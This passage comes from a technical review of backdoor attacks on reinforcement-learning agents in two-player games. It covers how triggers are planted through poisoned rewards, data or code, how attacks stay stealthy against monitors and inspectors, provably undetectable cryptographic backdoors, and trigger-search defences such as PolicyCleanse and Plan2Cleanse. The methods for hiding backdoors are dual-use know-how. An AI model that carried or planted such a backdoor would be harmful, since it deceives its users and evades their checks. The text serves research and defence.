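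Liu and colleagues use a table of read and write access to argue that earlier attackers need a lot of access. The original papers support this for the attacks in this section, although only InfrectroRL has to modify the victim's parameters. TrojDRL does not fit in a single row because its two attackers differ in their access to actions. A "writes rewards" entry also puts TrojDRL's single point of reward in the same category as SleeperNets' −99.

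The attackers in SCAB and TrojDRL each have some access that the other lacks. SCAB's attacker plays the practice matches as the victim's opponent, which TrojDRL's does not, but it looks weakest by this measure because it neither reads nor writes the victim's data. In a zero-sum game, it still comes close to having read access to the learner's reward, since it can work that reward out by reversing the sign of its own, unless the user has added bonuses.

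An attack method can also require more access than its stated threat model allows. In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker who can only insert images into a small share of the training data. Yet their method adds a term to the training objective that ties the trigger to the target action, which an attacker could not do by supplying data alone. In *TooBadRL*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who does not know the details of the learning algorithm or a normal agent's final weights. But they tune the trigger by following gradients through the policy network, so this attacker needs either the agent's network during training or a good substitute for it.

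### What would carry over to a competitive game

No two-player results are available, so the rest must be inferred from how the attacks work and from the rules of the games.

An opponent cannot draw a grey square on the screen, so an attacker who wants to set off the backdoor with legal moves has to plant a different trigger, such as the opponent standing still. This is harder to insert than a square in a single frame, because standing still takes several frames and the opponent's later positions have to follow from them. An outer-loop attacker could forge the whole sequence, but it would be simpler to wait until a practice opponent happens to make the trigger moves and edit only what comes next, without changing any observations. The proof in SleeperNets would then no longer apply, because it assumes that triggered states never occur in normal play, but the paper predicts that the attack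 will still work if such states are rare.

Triggers made of moves would probably be less reliable too. An opponent controls its own body but not the ball or the learner's position, so the rest of what the learner observes differs each time the trigger appears. Huang and colleagues had a similar problem with a real robot, where the attacker controlled part of the camera image but not the laser range readings. SleeperNets' success rate there was 21.3%. Lighting and camera angle may also have lowered that rate, so the figure is only a rough guide.

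Reward limits would matter less in the robot games than in Atari. In Run to Goal, the final ±1000 is the only reward for most of training, so the expected return lies between −1000 and 1000. The reward SleeperNets writes on a triggered step could therefore exceed the game's own range by at most one point. A user who checked only the size of rewards would miss it, but checking the timing would easily reveal it, because the game cannot give a reward of several hundred points in the middle of a match.

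In Pong, the two players' rewards almost always add up to zero. An attacker who edits only the learner's rewards creates nonzero sums, which anyone who has kept both players' reward records can also check for.

Self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself, could work against the attacker. Suppose a Pong agent has learned to idle whenever its opponent idles for four steps. An opponent learning to beat it would discover that idling wins points and do it more often. The agent would then lose points for responding to the trigger wherever the attacker had not edited the outcome. The attacker would have to edit the outcomes of a growing number of triggers, or the backdoor would weaken. Using a grey square as the trigger avoids this problem because neither player can draw one.

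The proofs for SleeperNets, inception and Daze also assume that the environment stays the same during training. In self-play, the opponent keeps changing, so the guarantees would hold at most for one version of the opponent at a time. TrojDRL's failures in Breakout, when the attacker made all its changes in one stretch of training, suggest that an attacker would need to keep interfering as the opponents improve.

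Daze looks like a good candidate for a two-player version because both players' moves pass through the simulator. The simulator could detect the trigger in the opponent's moves and scramble the learner's controls if the learner didn't take the attacker's target action. Losing control would hurt the learner's results against a competent opponent, but early in self-play the opponent is also moving more or less at random, so the punishment would have little effect until both players improved. The attacker would have to decide what happens to the opponent's move when the simulator repeats a state to let a learner that took the target action choose again. The simulator could discard the move, but the missing moves might reveal the attack.

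TrojanentRL would affect both agents in self-play, because the user would normally train both with the same library. Training every opponent in-house, as in PATROL, would not help against it.

InfrectroRL does not depend on how the agent was trained, but its switch fires only on a nearly exact pattern in a single input. In Pong, the pattern could be the opponent's paddle at a certain height in several stacked frames, and the switch would then fire whenever the paddle happened to rest there. In the robot games, an opponent would have to match particular joint angles almost exactly while trying to stay upright. Loosening the match would make the switch easier for the opponent to trigger but cause more accidental failures. Using a longer sequence of moves as the trigger would require changes to an LSTM's memory, which Vyas and colleagues did not attempt.

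An attacker who only supplies stored data edits it once and, unlike an outer-loop attacker, cannot respond to what the agent learns. Li and colleagues mention BAFFLE, an attack that damages an agent by poisoning a small part of such a dataset. For competitive games, the best evidence is BackdooRL, whose last stage is ordinary imitation of recorded matches. An attacker could publish match recordings, including some in which a player collapses after certain moves, and leave the training to the user. For this to work, the user would have to choose a network with enough memory, and the attacker would probably have to supply a large part of the data, since BackdooRL had little effect on the ant at its lowest poisoning rate.

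## What it means for the attack to be stealthy

Researchers call nearly all of these attacks stealthy, but they use the word for at least five different requirements, each of which assumes a different observer.

| Requirement | Observer | What the observer checks |
|---|---|---|
| Normal results without the trigger | A user testing the agent | Win rate or return against ordinary opponents |
| Ordinary training curves | A user who trains the agent | Return, match length and loss during training |
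| An inconspicuous trigger | A spectator | The opponent's moves |
| Ordinary action statistics | A program monitoring the agent in matches | How often, or with what probability, the agent takes each action |
| Nothing visible in the weights | An inspector who has the network | The parameters and any code around them |

An attack can meet one stealth requirement and fail another. SleeperNets agents play normally, but they can leave rewards in the training record that reveal the attack. BackdooRL's two-policy program also plays normally, but the switch between policies is visible in its code.

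Some definitions combine several requirements. Wang and colleagues require normal behaviour in normal matches and a trigger that escapes human auditing. Li and colleagues require a trigger that changes the agent's observations only slightly and that neither people nor standard defences detect. The small-change requirement suits a patch on a screen better than a legal move. For example, an opponent who stands still changes its position relative to the agent for the rest of the match, yet a spectator may not find this suspicious. Chen and colleagues call BackdooRL stealthy because a defender has to recognise a subtle pattern spread over several steps.

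### Normal results without the trigger

Rathbun and colleagues turn this requirement into a formula. The attacker should make the following quantity as small as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\,\left|V_{\pi^+}(s) - V_{\pi}(s)\right|\,\right]$$

Here $\pi^+$ is the backdoored policy, $\pi$ is a clean policy trained with the same algorithm, and $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ in the unaltered task. In a two-player game, $V$ also depends on the opponent, so the formula is defined only for a particular opponent. Two clean agents trained from different random seeds will differ a little, so a tester needs to know whether the suspect agent differs from clean agents by more than clean agents differ from one another.

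Detecting a small difference takes many matches. A user would have to play about 620 matches with each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the 7.4-point gap between BackdooRL's untriggered Sumo agent and the clean one, at the usual 5% significance level. The largest gap in the other three games, 1.1 points, would take about 32,000 matches per agent to detect, if it were real.

The poisoning rate could affect these results. In Run to Goal with ants, the triggered agent won 44.2% of matches when 10% of the training data was poisoned, 40.7% at 20%, 32.6% at 30% and 26.0% at 40%. Wang and colleagues conclude that a higher rate does more harm but is less stealthy. However, they measured only the harm and give no untriggered win rates for these agents. The user in their threat model never sees the recordings, so a high rate could raise suspicion only by making the agent play worse in untriggered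 matches. The rate would matter more to an attacker who published the recordings, since anyone could then count the matches in which a player collapses.

Liu and colleagues do report how SCAB affects ordinary play. These are their results in Pong for an agent trained using PPO and a CNN, where the best possible return is 21:

| Chance of starting a trigger, per step | Return in training | Return in tests without triggers | Trigger success rate |
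|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no attack) | 19.4 | 18.9 | n/a |
| 1% | 19.3 | 18.8 | 33.4% |
| 2% | 18.9 | 18.8 | 34.7% |
| 3% | 15.8 | 15.3 | 34.4% |
| 4% | 17.7 | 14.8 | 51.3% |
| 5% | 12.8 | 12.2 | 55.4% |

Liu and colleagues say that the backdoor does not interfere with normal play, which is true at 1% and 2% but not at the 3% they use for their main results. Going from 1% to 3% lowers the agent's return by 3.5 points and raises the trigger success rate by only one percentage point, so an attacker who wanted to stay hidden would do better to choose 1%. The drop was larger in Simple Push, a two-player game with continuous movement and negative returns. There, the untriggered test return fell from −24.4 to −42.7 at 3% and to −47.8 at 5%.

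### Whether a user without a clean run would notice

A return of 15.3 in Pong means winning by about 21 points to 6, and a return of 12.2 means winning by about 21 to 9. Either would probably satisfy a user who only wanted an agent that wins, but a user who knew that clean agents average about 19 would be suspicious. Well-known games have published scores to compare with, but a firm training an agent for its own market simulator would have no such scores.

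Chance could explain some of the drop, since the training return was higher at 4% than at 3%. But Liu and colleagues also report a clean training return in Pong of 19.3 ± 0.2 (95% confidence interval). If that interval reflects separate training runs, a fall to 15.8 is far outside normal variation.

For comparison, the user could train a second agent against an opponent they built themselves, then test both agents against a third opponent that neither has played. Repeating the training with the downloaded opponent wouldn't help, because every run would have the same problem.

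An easier check is to compare the agent's return in training with its return against someone else's opponent. SCAB's opponent gives away points, which should make the agent look better in training than it is. In Pong at 4%, the return fell from 17.7 in training to 14.8 in testing, and in Simple Push at 3% it fell from −32.6 to −42.7. But in Pong at 3% and 5%, the gap was about half a point, the same as for the clean agent. A clean agent that had overfit to one opponent could also show a large gap, so this check is weak.

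### Ordinary training curves

Liu and colleagues define stealth during training as performance that a user cannot distinguish from training without an attacker. They also describe a weaker standard, in which the training curves only have to be plausible, because an opponent that sometimes loses on purpose is bound to raise the learner's reward. A user needs a training run without an attacker to check the first standard, but can judge plausibility from experience alone.

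Their Pong curves for an LSTM agent at 3% look much like the clean ones. They also compare summary figures for CNN agents in all three games, but only at 1%, where the attack is mildest. The average match length barely changed in Pong and Boxing. In Surround, it rose 48%, from 1,241 steps to 1,837, and the 95% confidence intervals are far apart. The policy loss, which PPO minimises, also changed by more than its confidence intervals can account for.

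Liu and colleagues nevertheless say that the metrics show no noticeable differences. That holds for return, which was 9.3 in clean training and 9.2 under attack. A user who compared match length with a clean run would see a large difference, but without that comparison, a length of 1,837 steps would probably seem unremarkable.

### An inconspicuous trigger

Wang and colleagues say the trigger was "indiscernible to the human eye" in all of their experiments. They published videos but report no test with viewers. They also say that a long trigger is less stealthy, so at least some versions were visible to them. They say they chose standing still because it looks less odd than a strange movement but differs enough from normal play for the agent to recognise. This is a sensible reason for the choice, but it doesn't show that people fail to notice the trigger.

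Stealth would be easy to test. Viewers could watch pairs of short clips, one with the trigger and one without, and pick the clip they thought contained it. If they were right only about half the time, even after being told what to look for, the trigger would be stealthy. A second group who had not been told about triggers could test whether ordinary spectators become suspicious. Avoiding their suspicion is an easier standard for the attacker to meet.

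The length of the trigger makes a large difference in some games. The figures are the backdoored agent's win rates after the trigger.

| Trigger length | Run to Goal (ants) | Run to Goal (humanoids) | You Shall Not Pass | Sumo (humanoids) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 40.9% | 11.2% | 27.8% | 15.9% |
| 10 steps | 31.7% | 14.9% | 19.9% | 8.7% |
| 30 steps | 16.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| 50 steps | 17.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.1% |
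| 100 steps | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.7% |

The trade-off between effect and visibility is steepest for the ants. A five-step pause would be hard to spot, but the agent still wins 40.9% of its matches, compared with 49.9% when it sees no trigger. With a 100-step pause it wins only 5.0%, even though its opponent stood still for all that time in a race. In Sumo, pausing for more than ten steps gains the attacker nothing. In the two other humanoid games, a 30-step pause is enough to stop the agent from winning any matches.

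A typical humanoid match lasts 60 to 70 steps, so with a 100-step trigger the opponent would stay still for the whole match, which a spectator would easily notice. The attacker would also gain little in Run to Goal with humanoids, where at least 84% of matches ended in a tie at every trigger length.

Bending the left arm was a more effective trigger than standing still. When the opponent bent its left arm, the agent won none of its matches in You Shall Not Pass and 3.7% in Sumo, compared with 17.0% and 10.9% in the main experiment, where the opponent stood still. A humanoid that bends one arm while it keeps playing might also be less noticeable than one that stops moving. Nobody has tested that, and Wang and colleagues say only that stealth may differ between patterns.

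SCAB's short triggers are easier to hide in ordinary play. In Pong, Liu and colleagues tried three-move triggers with an LSTM agent. Moving up three times worked 65.1% of the time, but moving down, pausing and moving up worked only 14.5%. Ordinary players also move steadily when chasing the ball, so the more effective trigger should also look more natural.

Longer triggers did not help SCAB in Surround. When triggers filled 30% of play, the victim's average return was 0.7 with a four-step trigger but 6.5 with an eight-step one. This is partly because the opponent can fit only half as many eight-step triggers into the same share of play. A long trigger is less of a drawback for a BackdooRL attacker, who needs only one per match.

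### Ordinary action statistics

A runtime monitor watches the agent, not the opponent. Liu and colleagues found that without a trigger, their Surround agent produced the planted four-step response only 0.7% of the time, and an eight-step version 0.09% of the time. They conclude that the backdoor would be hard to detect by analyzing the agent's actions. But a backdoored agent can choose each action about as often as a clean one while its action probabilities differ, and Yu and colleagues report this kind of drift in BackdooRL agents even without a trigger. Whether the agent appears clean therefore depends on whether the monitor has access to those probabilities or only to the actions.

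### Nothing visible in the weights

The strongest results on hiding a backdoor from an inspector come from cryptography. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, compare an honest training procedure, which produces a classifier $h$, with a malicious one, which produces a classifier $\tilde h$ and a secret key. Anyone with the key can change an input slightly and make $\tilde h$ misclassify it. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient detector $D$ satisfies

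$$\left|\Pr[D(\tilde h)=1] - \Pr[D(h)=1]\right| \approx 0$$

where $D = 1$ means that the detector raises an alarm. "Efficient" means that its running time grows no faster than some power of the size of the problem. A detector that falsely accuses 5% of clean classifiers will therefore catch only about 5% of these backdoored ones.

Whether a backdoor can be detected depends on the detector's access. If the detector can only submit inputs and see outputs, an attacker can use digital signatures to add an undetectable backdoor to any classifier. The attacker adds code that treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and overrides the output when the signature is valid. Producing a valid signature without the secret key is infeasible, so a tester will practically never hit the trigger. The proof assumes only that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse)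 exist, which almost all of modern cryptography also requires. An inspector who can read the program may still see the signature check.

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove undetectability against an inspector who sees all the weights and the training data, but only for certain simple networks. Their main example uses random Fourier features:

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sgn}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\right)$$

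In honest training, the vectors $g_i$ are random draws from a normal distribution, and only the output weights $w_i$ are learned. The attacker draws each $g_i$ from a slightly different distribution, so that its inner product with a secret vector $k$ is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to an input then shifts every cosine by half a period, which reverses the sign of each cosine and of their sum, so the classification changes.

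To find this backdoor, an inspector would have to notice that the vectors $g_i$ line up in thin layers along one unknown direction. That is as hard as certain problems on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that also underlie much of post-quantum cryptography. For a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron, the proof relies instead on how hard it is to find a hidden, fully connected group in a large random graph. In both cases, the attacker follows the prescribed training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers.

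The construction can be built with ordinary Python libraries, as Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) did in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*. With well-chosen settings, the key changed the prediction for 99.9% of inputs, while a random key changed about half. Six statistical tests found no difference between the backdoored model and a clean one. The networks were too small for the lattice problem to be known to be hard, so the experiment is better evidence that the backdoor works than that it is undetectable. Collins and colleagues also point out that logs of past inputs might expose the backdoor, because its owner adds the same vector every time. In a game, match recordings could likewise expose a backdoor by showing the same odd moves before each defeat.

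Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, criticise the Fourier construction because someone without the key can efficiently find even stronger adversarial inputs, so the key gives its owner no real advantage. Their own backdoor works in deep networks whose first layer is random and fixed, with further conditions on the inputs and later layers. It is also undetectable, up to a small error, even to detectors with unlimited computing power. Unlike the Fourier construction, it makes two distant inputs produce almost the same output.

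In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) backdoor image classifiers of the kind people actually use. They add a faint signal to a pre-trained classifier's last layers and cover it with random noise. Under an assumption closely related to the one for ReLU networks, they prove that efficient inspectors cannot tell the result from the same classifier with only noise added. An inspector who has the original classifier can still see that someone changed it.

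The attack also reduced accuracy on clean images by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, so it could pass the inspector's check but still fail the user's accuracy tests. An accuracy test is an efficient detector because, if the noise alone leaves accuracy unchanged, as Choudhary and colleagues argue it does under certain conditions, a large drop would reveal the backdoor. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) also extends cryptographic backdoors to modern image classifiers, and describes white-box undetectability for general models as a question the 2022 work left open.

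### What this implies for game-playing agents

An agent that picks one of two moves from its current observation is a classifier, so the 2022 proofs apply directly to some policies. If the cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient detector can catch every backdoor in every agent with few false alarms. Developers therefore have to say which attacks or types of network their detectors cover.

A signature could in principle also serve as a trigger in a game. Suppose a developer hosts a Pong agent that starts losing when the opponent's moves encode a valid signature. With three possible moves per step, each step carries at most about 1.6 bits, so a 512-bit signature would take at least 323 steps. Someone testing the agent by playing against it could not realistically find the trigger. But the attacker would have to move the paddle in a random-looking pattern for those 323 steps and would probably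 lose several points while doing so. A spectator might well notice the pattern.

The published attacks on game-playing agents are not undetectable in this sense. Standing still for a few steps is such a simple trigger that random search has found working triggers in many BackdooRL agents. BackdooRL and SCAB also change what the agent learns, whereas the Fourier attacker changes only the random numbers. An efficient test can already tell backdoored agents from clean ones by differences in ordinary play, such as BackdooRL's lower win rate in Sumo or SCAB's lower return in Pong. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that backdoors planted by poisoning the training data would usually be detectable under their definition.

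Liu and colleagues cite the 2022 work when they say that backdoors remain "nearly undetectable" until the trigger appears, but its proofs do not support that claim for backdoors in general or for SCAB. Even without a proof, an attack may be hard to detect in practice, for example because the agent fails too slowly for the failure to show up in a short test. That depends on the tests used, though, and a better test could detect the attack.

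### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to remove it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing hands, which removes germs without anyone having to see them. Their method builds on an old technique for correcting faulty programs.

Suppose a program $P$ adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo $n$, keeping only the remainder after division by $n$, but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. A user who needs $x + y$ can pick a random number $u$, use $P$ to compute $x + u$ and $y - u$, and then use $P$ to add the two results, which cancels $u$. If the errors are spread at random, all three answers are right about 61% of the time, so a user who repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common result will almost always get the correct sum. An attacker who has corrupted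 the answer for one particular $x$ and $y$ gains nothing, because the user never uses $P$ to compute that sum directly.

The same idea works for a machine learning model if the correct answers follow a suitable pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for answers close to a linear or polynomial function, and for a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. The only assumptions they make about the model are ones the user can check, such as good average accuracy, however an attacker built it. A simpler defence, averaging the model's answers over small random changes to the input, can fail because an attacker can corrupt the model's answers to all the inputs near the one they care about.

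Game-playing agents don't obviously meet these conditions. The best move in Sumo is unlikely to be a simple function of the joint angles, and there may be several equally good moves, and so no single correct one to recover. The method also has to query the model on random inputs, but an LSTM agent's output depends on earlier observations in the match as well as the current one. If the trigger is already in the agent's memory, changing the current observation will not remove it. A defender would have to randomise whole histories and still be able to work out a good move from the outputs, and none of the proofs covers that case.

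## A defender who can only play against the agent

The least demanding defences against backdoors in games only require the defender to play against the agent. This defender has an environment, usually a simulator, where they control the opponent's moves and can see the agent's observations, actions and rewards. They don't have the agent's weights, its training data or any record of how the developer trained it. A user who buys access to an agent on the developer's servers is in this position.

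In most games, the defender can easily see the rewards by reading the score or working it out from the rules. A trustworthy environment is harder to guarantee. A simulator supplied by the attacker, for example, could hide the defender's test moves from the agent, so that the backdoor never shows up. *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) lists access to a clean environment as a standard assumption of defences in this field.

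### Training an opponent to find the trigger

PolicyCleanse, the defence that Guo and colleagues developed against BackdooRL, treats the search for a trigger as an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The defender freezes the suspect agent and uses PPO to train a probing opponent that tries to make it fail. Each attempt works as follows:

1. The probing opponent plays for $N$ steps, with $N = 10$ against humanoids and $N = 40$ against ants. At each step, its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed.
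2. The opponent then stands still for $M = 50$ steps while the defender adds up the agent's rewards, again with the sign reversed. The total is $R_{\text{sum}} = -\sum_{t=N}^{N+M} R^{(t)}$, where $R^{(t)}$ is the agent's reward at step $t$.
3. If $R_{\text{sum}}$ is abnormally high, the defender counts the opponent's moves as a trigger and gives the opponent a reward of 1000. Otherwise the opponent gets −1000.
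4. PPO updates the opponent, and the next attempt begins.

Step 2 includes a wait because a triggered agent doesn't start failing immediately. Guo and colleagues plotted the rewards of failing and winning policies and found them hard to tell apart at first but clearly different after about 40 steps. In a test on humanoids, detection improved as they lengthened the wait and was best at 50 steps.

To decide what counts as abnormal, the defender first runs the agent 500 times against an opponent that does nothing and records the negated reward $R$ each time. Guo and colleagues set the threshold at

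$$T = \text{median}(R) + 4 \times 1.4826 \times \text{median}\,\big|R - \text{median}(R)\big|$$

The last factor is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a run from the median. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the results follow a bell curve, so $T$ is about four standard deviations above a typical run. If the median is 20 and half of the runs fall within 5 of it, $T$ is about 50. A few extreme runs barely change either median, so this rule is safer than one based on averages.

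The reference opponent stands still, which is also BackdooRL's usual trigger. An ant with that trigger would fail in most of the 500 reference runs, so the defender would take failure to be normal. Guo and colleagues didn't run into this problem in their experiments because they gave each agent its own random trigger moves. Chen and colleagues use 500 random sequences of moves as their reference, which avoids this problem.

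This threshold was tested only on the ants. In the humanoid games, Guo and colleagues count a trigger as found when the agent falls over, since they reason that a backdoored humanoid has to fall to lose. Chen and colleagues also look for falls in humanoids. This rule is sensible for BackdooRL, but it requires the defender to know what failure will look like. It would miss a backdoor that made a humanoid lose a race by walking too slowly.

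Guo and colleagues tried the method on 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents for each game and body type, with 500 random seeds. A search run with one seed found a trigger within 2,000 rounds of training at least 11.6% of the time for ants and 36.6% for humanoids. They counted an agent as backdoored if any of its runs found a trigger, and with this rule they classified every agent correctly.

The search worked less well on agents that moved at random or stood still after the trigger, which lose less reliably than agents trained to fail fast. It worked better on agents with longer triggers. Running 2,500 rounds took about six hours on one RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, but the search usually found the first trigger within 1,000 rounds, or two to three hours.

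### Repair needs more access than detection

A defender who finds a trigger still has a backdoored agent. To repair it, Guo and colleagues take recordings of the agent failing and use reinforcement learning to find better moves for the same situations. They then retrain the agent by behavioural cloning on a mix of these corrected recordings and normal matches. They collected 10,000 normal matches in the ant game and 100,000 in each of the other games.

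PolicyCleanse can detect a backdoor without the agent's weights, but it needs them to retrain the agent. Chen and colleagues' comparison of defences lists the method as needing the weights, which is true only of retraining. A user of a hosted agent can therefore run the detection step and decide whether to keep paying for the agent, but cannot retrain it.

Because the last step is imitation, a defender who can only play against the agent might be able to train a new network on the corrected recordings instead of changing the original. This would take a large number of recorded matches and permission to copy the agent, and the copy might play worse. Guo and colleagues did not try it.

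### Searching a tree of moves

Plan2Cleanse, by Chen and colleagues, searches directly over sequences of moves, without a neural network for the probing opponent. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, best known from programs that play Go. The root of the tree is a state of the match, and each branch is a move the opponent could make there. The simulator plays the move, the agent responds, and the search scores the result by the negative of the agent's reward.

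An opponent in the robot games has infinitely many possible moves at each step, so the search needs a rule for choosing which to try. With a fixed probability, it picks at random from all possible moves. Otherwise, it picks from the Voronoi cell of the best move so far, which is the set of moves closer to that one than to any other it has tried.

Suppose a move is a single number between −1 and 1, and the search has tried −0.8, 0 and 0.6, with the best result at 0.6. The cell around 0.6 runs from 0.3 to 1, so the next move comes from that range. If that move is 0.4 and does better, the new cell runs only from 0.2 to 0.5. The search therefore becomes finer around moves that do well, while the random picks keep it from missing other areas altogether.

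The search passes scores back up the tree with the rule

$$\hat{Q}(s, a) \leftarrow r^{(-)} + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat{Q}(s', a')$$

where $r^{(-)}$ is the agent's negated reward after the opponent plays $a$ in state $s$, and $s'$ is the state that follows. Taking the maximum instead of an average suits the task, since the defender needs one sequence that works and does not care how the agent copes with the others. It also makes the search prone to flukes, which is a good reason for replaying each candidate before accepting it.

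Chen and colleagues built ten backdoored agents for each setting and ran each method with 500 random seeds and up to 1,000 episodes per seed. The table gives the trigger detection success rate, the share of search runs that found a working trigger. The last three rows come from their test on a simulated phone network.

| Backdoored agent | Random moves | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
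| Ant, Run to Goal | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Humanoid, Run to Goal | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Network controller that nearly always responds to its trigger | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Network controller that sometimes responds | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Network controller that rarely responds | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

Plan2Cleanse is clearly better in the robot games at this budget. Some of its lead comes from speed, because a learning opponent needs many episodes to play well. According to Chen and colleagues, PolicyCleanse originally detected triggers in about 80% of humanoid runs when given 3,000 episodes.

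Plan2Cleanse reportedly needed an average of 46 simulated steps per trigger for humanoids, compared with 765 for PolicyCleanse. Finding the first trigger likely took more than 46 steps. That many steps cover fewer than five sequences of ten moves, too few to guide the search much, and 1,000 episodes of random moves found a trigger in only 3% of runs. The average is probably low because the search, once it has found one trigger, finds many similar ones in few steps.

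### What random search reveals about the trigger

Guo and colleagues had not tried random search as a detection method, so their results could not show how much of PolicyCleanse's success came from learning. Learning made a large difference for humanoids, but for ants, random moves did about as well as PolicyCleanse at 1,000 episodes.

Random search could not succeed this often if the ant responded only to the exact trigger planted in it. An ant's move consists of eight numbers, so even if each number only had to land in the right tenth of its range, a random move would match one step of the trigger once in 100 million tries. Yet random search succeeded 58.6% of the time when given 1,000 attempts, which means that roughly one random sequence in 1,100 worked, if all the agents were equally easy to set off. The network must have learned to respond to a wide range of unusual moves, including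 the planted trigger.

Guo and colleagues' experiments provide similar evidence. Their triggers were 25 steps long by default, but the probing opponent made only ten moves against a humanoid and then stood still. The humanoids still fell, so they cannot have needed to see the whole trigger.

Chen and colleagues suggest that random moves work on ants because an ant's range of motion is limited. An ant's move does have fewer dimensions than a humanoid's, eight compared with 17. But their search used sequences of 60 moves for ants and ten for humanoids, so an ant sequence contains 480 numbers and a humanoid sequence only 170. The extra length may help explain the result, since a longer sequence is more likely to include a few moves that work.

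The definition of success for ants could also inflate the rate. A sequence counts as a trigger if the agent's return is far below what it gets against random sequences, but random search also tests random sequences, so some could qualify by chance. If returns followed a bell curve, about three in 100,000 would fall below the threshold, enough to produce a false trigger in 3% of runs. The rate would be higher if extreme returns were more common than a bell curve predicts. Chen and colleagues replayed their candidates, and their full search found no triggers in a clean ant, so chance probably does not account for most of the 58.6%. Running random search on clean ants would test this more directly.

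The detection rate for ants therefore depends heavily on how loosely the agent learned its trigger. If an attacker planted a narrower trigger, it would be harder to find with the same search.

Guo and Huang tested a case close to this. They compared ordinary BackdooRL agents with agents hard-coded to switch to a losing policy when the trigger appears. They measured how well several defences could tell backdoored steps from normal ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. PolicyCleanse scored between 0.617 and 0.786 on the learned backdoors, but only between 0.502 and 0.506 on the hard-coded ones, barely better than guessing. It was not designed to label individual steps, so its low scores are weak evidence about whether it can find a trigger.

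They argue that a hard-coded backdoor defeats optimisation-based methods because it bypasses the learned parameters. That cannot be the whole reason, because PolicyCleanse never uses the agent's parameters and learns only from playing against it. A more likely reason is that an exact rule produces no partial response for the search to follow. A network that has learned a trigger may play slightly worse when something similar appears, and the probing opponent can build on that, whereas a program that checks for one exact sequence plays normally until the whole sequence appears.

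A developer who keeps the agent on a server can use an exact rule instead of a loosely learned trigger. The digital signatures used in provably undetectable backdoors are an extreme version of such a rule. A user of a hosted agent may therefore face a backdoor that is harder to find, while also having less access to look for it.

### Agents that rarely respond

In Chen and colleagues' phone network, the controller assigns handsets to base stations and sets transmission power. The trigger comes from the attacker's handset. The defender counts a trigger as found if another handset with a previously stable signal loses its connection.

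Chen and colleagues sorted the backdoored controllers by how often they responded to their trigger. PolicyCleanse did slightly better than Plan2Cleanse on controllers that nearly always responded. On those that rarely responded, PolicyCleanse's detection rate was only 12.1%, and Plan2Cleanse's fell to 73.5%.

An unreliable backdoor is hard to find because even the right sequence usually fails to trigger it on a single try. If an agent responds to its trigger 10% of the time, the defender has to try the correct sequence 22 times for a 90% chance of seeing it work. Most search methods abandon a sequence after far fewer tries.

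The scoring rules probably explain why Plan2Cleanse works better. The probing opponent in PolicyCleanse gets 1000 for a success and −1000 for a failure, so a trigger that works 10% of the time scores −800 on average, not much better than the −1000 for moves that never work. Plan2Cleanse keeps the best result from each branch, so one success is enough for the search to return to that branch, although the candidate still has to work when the defender replays it.

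Whether a defender finds a trigger also depends on the environment. When the handsets were far from the base station, Plan2Cleanse found triggers in 72% of runs and PolicyCleanse in 40%. Both did worse close to the station, because the strong signal masked the effect of the controller's bad decisions. The equivalent in a competitive game would be testing an agent against an opponent so weak that the agent wins even when it is trying to lose.

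An attacker who could repeat the trigger all day on a network or in a market might accept a 10% success rate in return for being harder to catch.

### Correcting the agent's moves during a match

Plan2Cleanse can also protect an agent while it plays, without retraining it. The defender keeps a map of the triggers found earlier and compares each of the opponent's moves with it. If a move falls in a dangerous region of the map, the defender runs 500 short simulations from the current position, adding small random changes to the agent's choices, and plays the first move of the simulation that turns out best. One simulation leaves the agent's choices unchanged, so the defender can still choose the agent's original move. The rest of the time, the agent plays as usual.

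Against opponents using triggers, replanning raised the humanoids' win rate from 34.7% to 53.3%, while retraining with PolicyCleanse raised it to 39.7%. For ants, retraining worked better, with a win rate of 40.3% compared with 31.3% for replanning.

Chen and colleagues describe their defender as having black-box access, but replanning in a real match requires a good deal more than the ability to query the agent:

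- **A copy of the live match.** To search for triggers, the defender has to rewind a simulator to a state that the simulator itself produced. To correct a move, they have to load the state of a match going on somewhere else, including every position and velocity, and the agent's memory if it has one. Chen and colleagues argue that such short simulations can tolerate moderate errors. They tested the search with noisy rewards, but not replanning with an inaccurate simulator.
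- **Sight of the opponent's current move.** The procedure takes the opponent's move as an input before it chooses the agent's reply, whereas in these games both players move at once. The robots also observe each other's joint angles, not the commands sent to the joints. In practice, the defender would have to infer the opponent's last move and react a step late. That may be good enough against a trigger of ten or more steps.
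- **A guess about the opponent.** Each simulation runs several steps into the future, so the defender needs a stand-in for the opponent. A stand-in that plays differently from the real attacker could make a bad correction look good.
- **Time.** With 500 simulations of four steps each, one corrected move takes about 2,000 simulated steps.

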